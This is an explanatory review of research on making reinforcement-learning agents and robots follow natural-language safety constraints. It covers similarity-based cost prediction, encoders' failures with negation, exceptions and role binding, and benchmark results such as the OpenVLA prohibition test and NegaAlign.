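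People often state what is allowed and what is forbidden together. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang et al., 2024) extends the similarity method to several agents, under the name SMALL. One of its grid-world constraints is "Lava and grass are fine, but water is off-limits." When an agent steps on lava, the template produces "Agent is on a lava tile. Hazard detected!" Both texts mention lava, and the template labels it a hazard even though the constraint allows it. An encoder that compared these two texts directly could easily report a violation.

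Most of this problem disappears if a language model first shortens the constraint to "avoid water". Lou and colleagues tested this step on a map covered in lava except for one winding path. The agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode with shortening and 6.8 without it, for a similar reward. The language model therefore does much of the interpretation by identifying what the sentence forbids, which leaves the encoder the easier task of recognising it.

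Rules with exceptions are harder to shorten. If the language model reduces "Never put a hot pan on the mat without a trivet" to "no hot pans on the mat", the robot will avoid putting a hot pan on the mat even with a trivet, which the cook allows. If the model keeps the exception, the encoder has the same problem as before.

Lou and colleagues also say this step removes ambiguity. That seems too generous for a sentence like the cook's original, because a language model that shortens "while it is hot" to "hot pan" or "hot mat" has only picked one of the possible readings.

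### An embedding can label a constraint without carrying its meaning

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Lou and colleagues compared the predicted costs with the true ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are violations, and *recall* is the share of violations that the system flags. Fine-tuning raised precision only slightly, from 87.4% to 89.8%, but raised recall from 86.6% to 98.0%. The share of violations that the system missed therefore fell from 13.4% to 2.0%, a large gain from a short round of training.

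The researchers also replaced the encoder with an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The LSTM had no prior training on text, but it went through the same contrastive training as the original encoder. It predicted costs so badly that the agent's training collapsed. But when they gave the agent the true costs and used the LSTM only to indicate which constraint was in force, the agent performed very well.

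A network that is useless for one purpose can still be excellent for the other. Suppose an encoder turns every sentence against lava into (1, 0, 0), every sentence against water into (0, 1, 0) and every sentence against grass into (0, 0, 1). An agent that receives true costs incurs one whenever it sees (1, 0, 0) and steps on lava, so it learns to stay off lava when it sees that code. The codes are arbitrary, and swapping them before training would make no difference. The embedding is a label that lets the agent tell constraints apart, and the agent learns from the costs what each constraint forbids.

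An embedding that only labels a constraint does not help predict costs by comparison. The comparison requires the embedding of "avoid lava" to be close to the embedding of "the agent is on a lava tile", but the contrastive training never pairs a constraint with a description. An encoder with extensive prior training on text can still place the two close together, because it has already learned that both sentences are about lava. Its embeddings therefore capture the topic, but they may contain little about whether lava is compulsory, harmless or off-limits, which is the part of the meaning that a safety judgement depends on.

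A low violation count therefore does not show that an agent's encoder understands the constraints. If the agent trained on true costs, labels would have been enough. The count can mislead even when the agent trained on predicted costs. In some of Lou and colleagues' tasks, their agent was safer than agents that received the true costs. They suggest that the predictor mistook risky but permitted actions for violations, which made the agent more cautious.

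Lou and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether the agent had violated the constraint. GPT-3.5 did worse than any other option they tested, and GPT-4 did better but still worse than the similarity test. Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison is little help in choosing a method today.

### Training similarity to stand for violation

TTCT, the trajectory-level method of Dong and colleagues, trains on pairs that match each trajectory with a constraint it violates. A trajectory's embedding should therefore end up close to a constraint's embedding only if the trajectory violates that constraint, not merely because the two share a subject.

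Training compares many trajectories and texts at once. For a trajectory τ and texts y₁ to y_N, the system turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(yᵢ | τ) = exp(s(τ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(τ, yⱼ))

s is the cosine similarity multiplied by a scale that the system learns. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from a target that favours the texts that τ violates, and it does the same for each text across the trajectories. One trajectory can match several texts. An agent that walks through water and then onto lava violates both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava".

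A second loss deals with timing. Let p_t be the probability that the system assigns to step t as the step that best matches the constraint, and let T now stand for the last step, at which the violation occurs. The loss is

L = −(1/T) [Σ log(1 − p_t) + log p_T]

with the sum running over all steps before T. It is low when the match is strong at the last step and weak before it. For "Don't drive car after you drink wine", this teaches the system to react to the driving and not to the wine.

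TTCT also gives small costs to earlier steps as a warning. One part of the system predicts a total cost from the text, another predicts a cost for each step before the violation, and training makes the step costs add up to the total. Neither number comes from the environment, so the size of a warning has no fixed meaning. In one example from Dong and colleagues, though, the warnings are sensible, because the system assigns a higher cost to lava, which takes three health points under the constraint, than to grass, which takes two.

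On the grid, an agent that used TTCT violated its constraint in 28% of episodes, compared with 61% for an agent that used the same learning algorithm and the true costs. The two earned almost the same reward. An agent that ignored constraints violated them in 88% of episodes. Across three algorithms and two environments, agents that used TTCT always had a lower violation rate than those that used the true costs.

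An estimated cost can work better than the true cost here because the true cost comes only at the moment of violation, which leaves the agent to work out which earlier steps led to it. TTCT provides warnings along the way. When Dong and colleagues removed the warnings, the violation rate on the grid rose from 28% to 56%, close to the 61% with true costs. In two of the six combinations, the version without warnings did worse than the one with true costs. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the warnings, and there is little sign that TTCT recognises violations better than the rule that defines them. Even with the warnings, the agent breaks its safety constraint in more than a quarter of episodes, which is too often for use in a kitchen.

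It is also unclear how far TTCT relies on the meaning of its constraints. Dong and colleagues used more than 200 constraints, including limits on how often the agent may touch something, required distances and simple arithmetic on health points. They randomly assigned 80% of the trajectory-constraint pairs to training and 20% to testing, so a sentence in the test data can also occur in the training data with a different trajectory. An encoder could therefore do well by treating each sentence as a label for a class of trajectories. The researchers also tried the system in a new environment with a wall of lava, and violations stayed about as low as with true costs. That is encouraging, but the experiment mainly tests new surroundings. A better test of whether the encoder uses meaning would keep some sentences out of training entirely, especially ones that reuse familiar words to state a different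 condition.

### The same test when violations are rare

TTCT judged whether trajectories violated constraints with an accuracy of 0.98, a recall of 0.982 and a precision of 0.808. The precision means that about four in five of its alarms were real, but that proportion depends on how common violations were in the test data. Dong and colleagues do not report the share of violations alongside the results, but readers can calculate it from these three figures.

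Let p be the share of cases that are violations. The system misses 1.8% of them, or 0.018p of all cases. It catches 0.982p. Since 80.8% of its alarms are real and 19.2% are false, the false alarms amount to

0.982p × 0.192 / 0.808 ≈ 0.233p

If p is the share of test cases that were violations, misses made up 0.018p of all cases and false alarms made up 0.233p. An accuracy of 0.98 means that the two add up to 0.02, so p is about 0.08. False alarms were therefore about 1.9% of all cases, or 2.0% of the safe ones.

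Now suppose that violations become rarer, while the system still catches 98.2% of them and still raises a false alarm in 2.0% of safe cases. For every 10,000 cases, the numbers are approximately these:

| Share of violations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 786 | 14 | 187 | 81% |
| 1% | 98 | 2 | 201 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 203 | 5% |

When violations make up 1% of cases, two out of three alarms are false, even though the system is the same, because there are more safe cases for it to flag by mistake. The published accuracy is rounded, so violations could make up anywhere from about 6% to 10% of the test cases, which would put precision at the 1% rate between 28% and 40%.

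The calculation may still underestimate false alarms. Dong and colleagues compared each trajectory in a batch with every text in the batch, so many of the safe cases were probably trajectories paired with constraints that had little to do with them, which are easy to classify correctly. A kitchen robot has the same few constraints all day, and many of its safe cases involve the objects those constraints mention, such as a cool pan on the plastic mat. If those cases are harder, the false alarm rate will be above 2%.

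How much a false alarm matters depends on the use. During training in a simulator, it makes the agent a little too careful. In a safety filter, it stops the robot for no reason, and a cook whose robot keeps stopping may well switch the filter off.

### Separating relevance from the verdict

Later work has increasingly given similarity a smaller role. Wang and colleagues found as early as 2024 that relying on the similarity score alone could lead to a poor understanding of the constraints. The version of SMALL that Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 therefore asks a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether the agent has violated the constraint. The predicted cost is

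ĉ = v × max(0, d)

where v is 1 if the language model answers yes and 0 if it answers no, and d is a score that increases with similarity. Wang and colleagues explain that similarity indicates whether a situation is relevant to the constraint, and the yes-or-no answer decides whether it is a violation. A hot pan on a trivet can then be highly relevant and still cost nothing, as long as the language model answers correctly.

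In one test, two simulated four-legged robots had to reach targets without touching certain objects. The full system earned a reward of 11.6 with a violation cost of 5.8. Without the yes-or-no answer, the violation cost was 4.8, a difference within the variation between runs, but the reward fell to 5.1. The robots stayed safe by avoiding much that the constraint allowed, as one would expect if similarity flags everything relevant to it.

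Another result is harder to explain. When the researchers removed the language model and used only the encoder, the cost rose to 10.8 and the reward to 12.5, so the robots became less careful instead of more. According to the 2024 description of the same experiment, the researchers removed the whole text-generating model. That model also shortens the constraints, so the encoder may have had to work with the original wording, which could explain the result.

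To test whether SMALL depends on language, Wang and colleagues replaced the constraint embeddings with random numbers. The cost rose from 5.8 to 34.5, and they conclude that the system's success comes from understanding the constraints. But a random embedding is unlikely to be similar to any description, so the predicted costs shrink towards zero and no longer discourage unsafe behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the embedding has to be about the right subject, but not that the system can tell what a sentence says about that subject.

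The constraints would not have revealed the difference. According to the 2024 version, all the constraints in this task were about avoiding the same hazards, so robots that ignored the wording and always kept away from blue circles would have done well. All 83 sentences in the 2024 list for the grid world allow lava and grass and forbid water. Swapping "lava" and "water" in those sentences would be a more informative test, because it would change the correct behaviour but not the subject matter.

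The same issue arises for agents that work with text. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) carries over the idea of turning a written rule into a cost function, with "Do not reveal private data" as an example. A plain similarity test would work poorly for this rule because it would rate the safe reply "I cannot reveal private data" as much closer to the rule than a reply consisting of someone's home address, which breaks it.

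Similarity between sentences and images has a related weakness. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, to compare frames from a racing simulator with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". It tested several scores over periods of 1 to 40 steps, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and higher values mean that the score rises before contact. All 96 results were below chance, between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores gave no advance warning of a collision even with "about to" in the description.

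Research on conflicting rules suggests that models detect conflicts better when they read both texts together than when they compare embeddings. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, looked for pairs of rules in a police department's documents that an officer could not follow at the same time. A search by embedding similarity placed the matching rule among the ten nearest results for 84.6% of redundant pairs but only 57.1% of conflicting ones. These figures are rough because they come from 13 redundant and 14 conflicting pairs. When language models were given both rules and asked to classify the relation between them, the more capable ones recognised between 73% and 89% of conflicts. The search missed a conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear their uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear it on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule was among the other's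 20 nearest neighbours.

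## Negation, exceptions and permissions

The two police rules about uniforms differ mainly in that one contains "never" and the other "must", and the meaning of many safety constraints depends on a similarly small word. Unlike a command such as "Put the pan on the mat", which describes something to achieve, a prohibition describes something to avoid. If a system loses the "not" or "never", it is left with a description of what the speaker wanted to prevent.

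Exceptions and permissions also depend on small words:

| Sentence | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Never put a hot pan on a mat. | a hot pan on any mat |
| Never put a hot pan on a mat, except the cork one. | a hot pan on any mat but the cork one |
| Put the hot pan on any mat except the cork one. | the hot pan on the cork mat |
| You may put a hot pan on the cork mat. | nothing |
| You need not put the hot pan on a mat. | nothing |

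"Except" removes the cork mat from the failure set in the second sentence and adds it in the third, so a system cannot handle the word by always avoiding whatever follows it. It also cannot treat every "not" as a prohibition, because "need not", unlike "must not", does not forbid anything. A permission forbids nothing by itself, but it can cancel an earlier prohibition.

### Why encoders tend to lose the word "not"

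"The pan is hot" and "The pan is not hot" come up in the same kinds of conversation and share nearly all their words, so a text encoder, which learns from context, will probably give them similar representations.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how close text encoders place a sentence to its negation. For one test sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", nine encoders gave cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 with a paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negation. Eight of the nine placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

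The polar bear sentence is a severe case of a common error. Cao also took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. On average, eight encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the first sentence than the negation was 77% of the time. For pairs that people had rated as only roughly equivalent, this fell to about half the time.

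Text encoders can rate contradictory sentences as similar, and counting negative words would not fix this. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report that a widely used encoder rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). The "hoax" sentence contradicts the original without using a negative word, while the "no doubt" sentence uses one and agrees with the original.

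Encoders for images and text have a further problem with negation because they learn from captions, and people rarely caption a photograph with what is missing from it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, cite an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions in the training data contain a negation. Even those captions teach little about negation, because a model such as CLIP trains by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" hardly ever appear in the same batch, so a model can do well by matching "dog" and "grass" and ignoring the rest.

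### Below chance on NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays, to test how well these models handle negation. In one of its two tasks, the model has to pick the true caption for an image from four that differ in what they affirm or deny. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better than smaller ones.

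On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative but 3% of the time when it was negative, which is far worse than guessing. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the false ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" matches "dog" to the photograph and picks the false caption. Ignoring negation therefore causes systematic errors, which are worse for a safety check than random ones.

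Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted embeddings from a text-only encoder, in which the affirmed and negated captions separated neatly. This can be consistent with Cao's measurements, because "not" can shift every sentence in the same direction but much less than a change of topic would.

### Absent, unused or used wrongly

The statement that a model does not understand negation may mean one of three things: its representation does not encode the negation, the encoded negation has too little effect on the output, or it shifts the output in the wrong direction. The distinction matters in practice because an effect that is only too weak can be strengthened without retraining the encoder.

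CLIP does represent negation. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate each of 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, to tell the originals from the negations. In all three versions of CLIP they tested, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time at the fourth layer of the text encoder. But the classifier only has to detect that a caption negates something, so it could score 99% without distinguishing a missing pan from a missing trivet.

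Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, then tested what effect the trace has. For queries of the form "no X", CLIP scored an image without the object above an image with it only 11.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the query "a X", it scored the image with the object higher 88% of the time. CLIP therefore favoured the image with the object about equally often for both queries, as one would expect if it treats "no X" as another way of writing "X".

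To see why, they split the embedding of each query into two parts. One part is what the query shares with the embeddings of the objects it names. The other is whatever is left over, including any effect of "no". Here is the idea with invented numbers. Let the first position stand for "pan" and the second for the absence of a pan, and compare by multiplying position by position and adding up:

- The query "no pan" is (1, 0.3).
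- A picture with a pan is (0.8, −0.1), which scores 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77.
- A picture without a pan is (0.3, 0.2), which scores 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.36.

The second position favours the right picture, but it is too small to change the ranking. If we multiply it by ten in the query, the scores become 0.5 and 0.9, and the picture without a pan ranks first. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the leftover part of real queries, accuracy on "no X" rose from 12% to about 66%. So for a single negation, the query contains the information needed, but the scoring makes little use of it.

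Amplifying the leftover part cannot help with "neither A nor B", however, because ranking by that part alone put images with neither object ahead only 17% of the time. Here CLIP uses the information wrongly, perhaps because naming two objects mainly makes both prominent. These results come from one small version of CLIP, tested on everyday objects with queries about one or two of them, so the queries for which the information goes unused or is used wrongly may differ in other models.

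### Repairs to the encoder

Sammani and colleagues tried to strengthen the trace by shifting CLIP's internal representations along the direction their classifier had found. On 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the top result was still right only 54% of the time, up from 45%. This roughly matched a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on negation data for 12 million images, which is impressive for a method that needs 4,000 captions.

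Cao gave more weight to the positions in a text embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder test with double negatives and opposites, where guessing scores 33%, eight encoders averaged 59%. Weights learned from simple negations raised the average by only about two points, while weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind raised it by about fifteen.

Fine-tuning the encoder also raises benchmark scores, but it is less clear that it teaches negation. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on millions of synthetic captions, which raised its score on the four-way questions about one set of photographs from 39% to 54%. When Alshehri and colleagues gave the same fine-tuned model their "no X" test, it scored 12.7%, barely above the original, and all five fine-tuned models they compared scored below 20%. Truong and colleagues had more success with a text encoder. Its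 score rose from 8% to 41% on a search test where guessing scores 25%, but its scores for ordinary search and for grouping texts by topic each fell by about seven points.

Another approach handles negation outside the encoder. Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP's score for a whole query is close to the average of its scores for the objects in the query. For "a pan and no trivet", suppose the pan scores 0.9 and the trivet scores 0.8 when present and 0.1 when absent. Averaging gives 0.85 with the trivet and 0.5 without it, so the image that violates the query scores higher. Their method uses a language model to split the query into its parts, scores each object separately, and replaces the trivet's score *p* with 1 − *p*. Taking the lower of the two scores, which simplifies their method, then gives 0.2 with the trivet and 0.9 without it.

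Subtracting outside the encoder ranked "no X" correctly 88.7% of the time. On a wider test of "not", "and", "or", "but not" and "neither", the full method reached 85.5%, compared with 58.3% for plain CLIP and 73.2% for the best fine-tuned version. Accuracy depended on how well CLIP detected the objects, with 90% where detection was good and 76% where it was not. The method also works only when a person or program has correctly identified what the sentence negates.

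For a rule like "never without a trivet", this seems the most promising repair because the logic is explicit and an engineer can check it.

### The OpenVLA prohibition experiment

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tests whether a robot policy obeys a prohibition. It uses OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove. Because the scene is the same for every task, only the instruction specifies which one the robot should do. The simulator reports which task the robot has completed.

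On plain instructions, OpenVLA completed the right task in 78% of 352 runs. The researchers then gave it 120 runs with a prohibition, in five phrasings:

| Phrasing | Runs | Runs in which the robot did the forbidden task |
|---|---|---|
| not | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| do not | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| don't | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| never | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| you must not | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Total | 120 | 95 (79%) |

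The robot was about as likely to do a task when the instruction forbade it as when the instruction requested it. In the 25 runs where it didn't do the forbidden task, it stalled and completed nothing. These stalls are weak evidence of obedience, because the robot also stalled every time it failed a requested task, and at about the same rate. In 92 matched cases with the same tasks and starting positions, it did the task 81 times when told to and 76 times when told not to, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lower figures for "don't" and "never" come from only 20 runs each, and the less familiar wording may have disrupted the robot.

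Srivastava and Aqlan also trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the model's internal activity. One probe distinguished "not" from harmless insertions of the same length, such as "please". Its accuracy was 100% at layer 4 but fell to 76% by layer 28 (chance is 50%). Another probe identified which of the ten tasks the robot was pursuing. It gave task X a probability of at least 0.73 at every layer up to the 28th, whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". When the instruction was for a different task, the probability was 0.05 or less.

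The model encodes the word "not", but the goal information hardly changes. A successful probe shows only that information can be recovered from the model's activity, not that the model uses it. The goal information does affect behaviour. When the researchers added a fixed pattern to the activity for the instruction words at layer 8, to push the robot towards another task, it switched to that task in 12 of 18 runs.

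The usual monitors would not have caught the problem, because they predict whether the robot is about to fail, and a robot that competently puts the bowl on the stove is not failing. One such monitor flagged 7% of the forbidden runs, and another, based on how uncertain the robot's actions were, flagged 21%. A monitor that compared the goal probe with the prohibition flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but it also flagged all 25 stalls, so it did no better than a rule that raises an alarm whenever the instruction contains "not". Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that a system built on such a model should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction. This fits Tabbara and colleagues' experience that adding constraints to a robot's instructions could have little effect.

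It is uncertain how far the result extends, because it comes from one model in one simulated scene, and none of the ten instructions used to fine-tune the model contained a negation. The prohibitions were also unusual, because each ruled out a whole task and offered no alternative. Srivastava and Aqlan did not test prohibitions like the cook's, which restricts how the robot does another job.

### Training a robot to respect exclusions

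*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that combine a task with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". Its benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios. Some exclude an object, a property such as colour, or a destination. Others use a comparison ("not the nearest one") or combine several exclusions. A run succeeds only if the robot finishes the task and respects every exclusion.

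After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 92.77% of runs with ordinary instructions and 2.60% of runs with an exclusion. A robot that ignored the exclusion and picked one of two drinks at random would be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests that naming an object makes the robot more likely to pick it, even when the name follows "except".

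Li and colleagues' repair, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations by a robot. For each instruction with an exclusion, the researchers write down at least one ordinary instruction that satisfies it and one that violates it. "Pick up the drink that is not red", for example, goes with "pick up the drink that is green" and "pick up the drink that is red". They then insert small trainable layers into the model and leave everything else as it was. Each layer changes the internal representation *h* of a word in the instruction to

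h′ = h + g × Δh

Here Δh is a learned correction that moves the instruction towards the satisfying one. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 for instructions with an exclusion and towards 0 for all others, so that the others pass through nearly unchanged.

In π0.5, the instruction affects the robot's movements mainly through the way the model represents the image, so training must correct that representation as well as the words. The researchers find the parts of the image that the model represents differently under the satisfying and violating instructions, then train the model so that "not red" produces the same representation there as "green". Without this step, success on exclusions was only 21%. With this step but ungated layers in place of the gated ones, success on exclusions was 87%, but success on ordinary instructions fell to 41%.

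The full method raised success on exclusions from 2.60% to 88.45% and left success on ordinary instructions at 92.51%. Training on actual demonstrations of the exclusions reached 88.60% but took 180 hours, compared with about five for the full method. Two other robot models improved less, to 58% and 63%. On a real robot arm, π0.5 went from 31 successes in 250 runs to 222. When told to put a bowl into the microwave, "except the stainless-steel bowl", the repaired policy succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts and the original in none. The repaired policy did worst when asked for a piece of tableware "but not the knife", with 37 successes out of 50.

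The gains are large. The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 runs when someone asked for it directly, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain objects.

### Whether the repair extends to new exclusions

Li and colleagues tested the same instructions they used in training, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. The positions of the objects varied between runs, but the exclusions stayed the same. This matches the researchers' stated aim of adapting a robot to a given set of instructions. The tests do not show whether the robot has learned what "except" means or only how to respond to 18 particular sentences.

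The training pairs give some reason for doubt because they match each exclusion with only one permitted action. "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" is paired with "pick the farthest cup", and "do not choose the biggest one" with "choose the smallest one". But a cup in the middle is not the nearest one either. A robot that has learned "not the nearest" as a synonym for "the farthest" will do well while the farthest cup is there but fail once it is removed.

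One NegaBench scenario could provide a test with little effort. It has chips, fries and a hamburger, and the training instructions exclude the chips or the fries but never the hamburger. Asking for "any food except the hamburger" would show whether what the robot learned about exclusion carries over to a familiar object in a familiar scene. A harder test would use "except" to relax a prohibition. If the robot has learned to avoid whatever follows the word, then "never put a hot pan on a mat, except the cork one" might make it avoid the only safe mat. "Unless" would also need testing, since it appears in none of the 18 instructions.

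Attempts to fix how image-text models handle negation suggest caution here. Xiao and colleagues report that one fine-tuned version of CLIP scored 99.7% on the kind of negated captions it had trained on, but 25.7% on NegBench questions, where guessing scores 25%. Sammani and colleagues found that two other fine-tuned models did slightly worse than plain CLIP on unusual scenes such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", though the difference was one query out of ten. NegaAlign may do better, since its gate at least separates detecting an exclusion in an instruction from deciding how to handle it.

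A more flexible option is to have a language model rewrite each exclusion as an ordinary instruction before the robot receives it. Li and colleagues tried this with a small model of two billion parameters, and success on exclusions reached 56%. Some of the rewrites were good, but "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate", which drops the exclusion. A stronger rewriting model might well do better.

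### Language models and negated moral statements

Large language models process a sentence more thoroughly than an encoder that compresses it into one list of numbers, but their answers can also depend on whether a question contains "not". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store, and the models had to agree or disagree with either "he should rob the store" or "he should not rob the store". The experiment tests opinions about what someone else should do and, as Elkins and Chun stress, does not test whether a model obeys a prohibition addressed to it.

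The researchers counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. By that measure, four small models with one to four billion parameters endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". They therefore agreed with about a quarter of the proposals under either wording, as they would if they ignored "not" and disagreed with most proposals. Endorsement changed less in larger commercial models, rising from 25% to 34% in the American ones and falling from 37% to 21% in the Chinese ones.

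The measure exaggerates endorsement, because a model can disagree with "he should not" without recommending robbery. Two people read a sample of 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not. In some of these, the model gave a one-word answer supporting the action and then reasoned against it. The models had to answer before giving their reasoning, which may have made such contradictions more likely. In the one direct comparison, a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that does not.

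*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a related audit of 23 models, reports that some endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time when asked whether someone should not do it. The audit treats rejecting "should not" as logically equivalent to accepting "should", which is too strict because both statements can be false when an action is permitted but not required. In the sample of 198 responses, people found only one that clearly took this middle position. The models had to either agree or disagree, which made this position hard to express, so a test of whether models understand "may" would have to offer it as an answer.

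## Roles, relations, quantities and order

"Never put the pan on the mat" and "Never put the mat on the pan" contain the same words but forbid different things. A system that interprets "never" correctly can still confuse them.

*Binding* is the matching of properties to objects, which distinguishes "a red pan and a blue mat" from "a blue pan and a red mat". A *relational role* is the part an object plays in a relation, such as being on top or underneath. Many constraints also depend on a number or on the order of two events. In each case, a small change to the sentence can reverse the correct judgement without changing the topic.

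### What averaging loses and a transformer adds

The simplest way to embed a sentence is to give every word a fixed list of numbers and take the average. Take these invented lists:

- "pan" is (4, 1, 1).
- "on" is (0, 1, 2).
- "mat" is (2, 4, 0).

For "pan on mat", the three lists add up to (6, 6, 3), so their average is (2, 2, 1). "Mat on pan" uses the same three lists, so its average is also (2, 2, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two phrases is exactly 1. Other numbers would give the same similarity, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

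*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves that if a text encoder's output depends only on which words occur and how often, it gives the same embedding to two sentences that use the same words in a different order. No picture can then match one sentence better than the other, however good the image encoder is.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current text encoders, avoids this. It marks the position of each word, and its attention mechanism lets the list for each word depend on the words around it. Suppose "mat" stays (2, 4, 0) at the end of the phrase but becomes (2, 4, 3) at the start. "Mat on pan" then averages to (2, 2, 2) instead of (2, 2, 1). The two phrases now have different averages, but their similarity is still 0.96, so a system with a similarity threshold would probably treat them alike.

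Real encoders also place such sentences close together. Lo tested the text encoders of 18 image-text models on captions like "a red car and a blue dog" and the same captions with the colours swapped. The average distance between the two embeddings ranged from 0.195 to 0.321 across models, which corresponds to cosine similarities of roughly 0.98 to 0.95.

Much of this closeness comes from shared words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines agent systems that use a similarity threshold as a check. In its test sentences, an edit that reversed the meaning typically kept most of the original words, while a faithful rewrite kept very few. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did in all 180 direct comparisons. When the design controlled for word overlap, however, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Encoders are therefore sensitive to the change in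 meaning, and comparisons that ignore overlap, including some of those on negation, understate that sensitivity. A similarity check can still fail in practice, because a dangerous sentence often shares nearly all its words with a safe one.

A fair test of roles needs both a rewording that keeps the roles and a sentence that swaps them. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares a sentence about a lawyer saving an author with its passive form and with one in which the author saves the lawyer. *Sentence Smith* (2025) generates swaps automatically, turning "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". In a kitchen, "The pan is on the mat" should be closer to "The mat is under the pan" than to "The mat is on the pan".

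### An argument that CLIP cannot represent binding

CLIP is a *dual encoder*, which means it embeds the picture and the caption separately, as arrows of length 1, and compares only the two results. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that this design rules out correct binding even with perfect encoders. They ask whether any arrangement of the arrows could meet a list of conditions.

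The basic conditions concern content. A picture of a pan and a mat should be closer to "pan" than to "kettle", and two pictures of pans should be closer to each other than to a picture of a mat. A further condition is that a picture of a red pan and a blue mat must not have the same embedding as one of a blue pan and a red mat. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The best place for a picture of two objects is the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length 1.
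2. Giving an object a colour shifts its embedding slightly towards the embedding of the colour word.
3. A red pan and a blue mat therefore add up to pan + red + mat + blue, with suitable weights.
4. A blue pan and a red mat add up to the same four terms with the same weights.
5. The two pictures therefore have the same embedding, which breaks the binding condition.

Kang and colleagues give related arguments about spatial relations and negation. They conclude that no CLIP-like space can meet both the basic conditions and any of the others.

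The first two steps need more than the conditions provide. For step 1, the conditions only require a ranking, with "pan" above "kettle", which many positions satisfy. Kang and colleagues replace the ranking with one optimal position, which they find by treating the sum of all the object embeddings as roughly zero because, they say, random arrows point in all directions. But the sum of 100 random, nearly perpendicular arrows of length 1 has a length of about 10. The sum is zero only for special arrangements, such as perfectly evenly spaced arrows.

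Kang and colleagues call step 2 a strong assumption. When they simulate departures from it by adding random noise, the two pictures stay almost identical. But the binding condition only requires that the pictures differ slightly. A perfect encoder would also depart from step 2 systematically rather than at random, for instance by shifting red pans and red mats in different directions.

The argument about spatial relations has a similar gap. It uses three pictures. The first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third, so it should be fairly close to both. The optimisation makes this impossible by placing the distinguishing parts of the second and third pictures in exactly opposite directions, but the conditions do not require that placement.

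### What Lo proves instead

Lo shows that a slightly different list of conditions, which includes binding, can be met. Placing every picture at the same point as its own caption, and different scenes at different points, gives each picture a score of 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with any other, including the one with the colours swapped. This can be combined with ranking the objects present above the absent ones, as long as no scene has more objects than half the length of the embedding (256 objects for an embedding of 512 numbers).

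Lo's list leaves out the requirement that pictures of the same object stay close together. No one knows whether adding it would create a contradiction, so it is still an open question whether Kang and colleagues' full list can be satisfied. The existence of a good arrangement also doesn't mean that training will find it.

A longer embedding is therefore unlikely to fix this problem. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) links an embedding's length to the sets of documents a search can return, but that is a separate limit.

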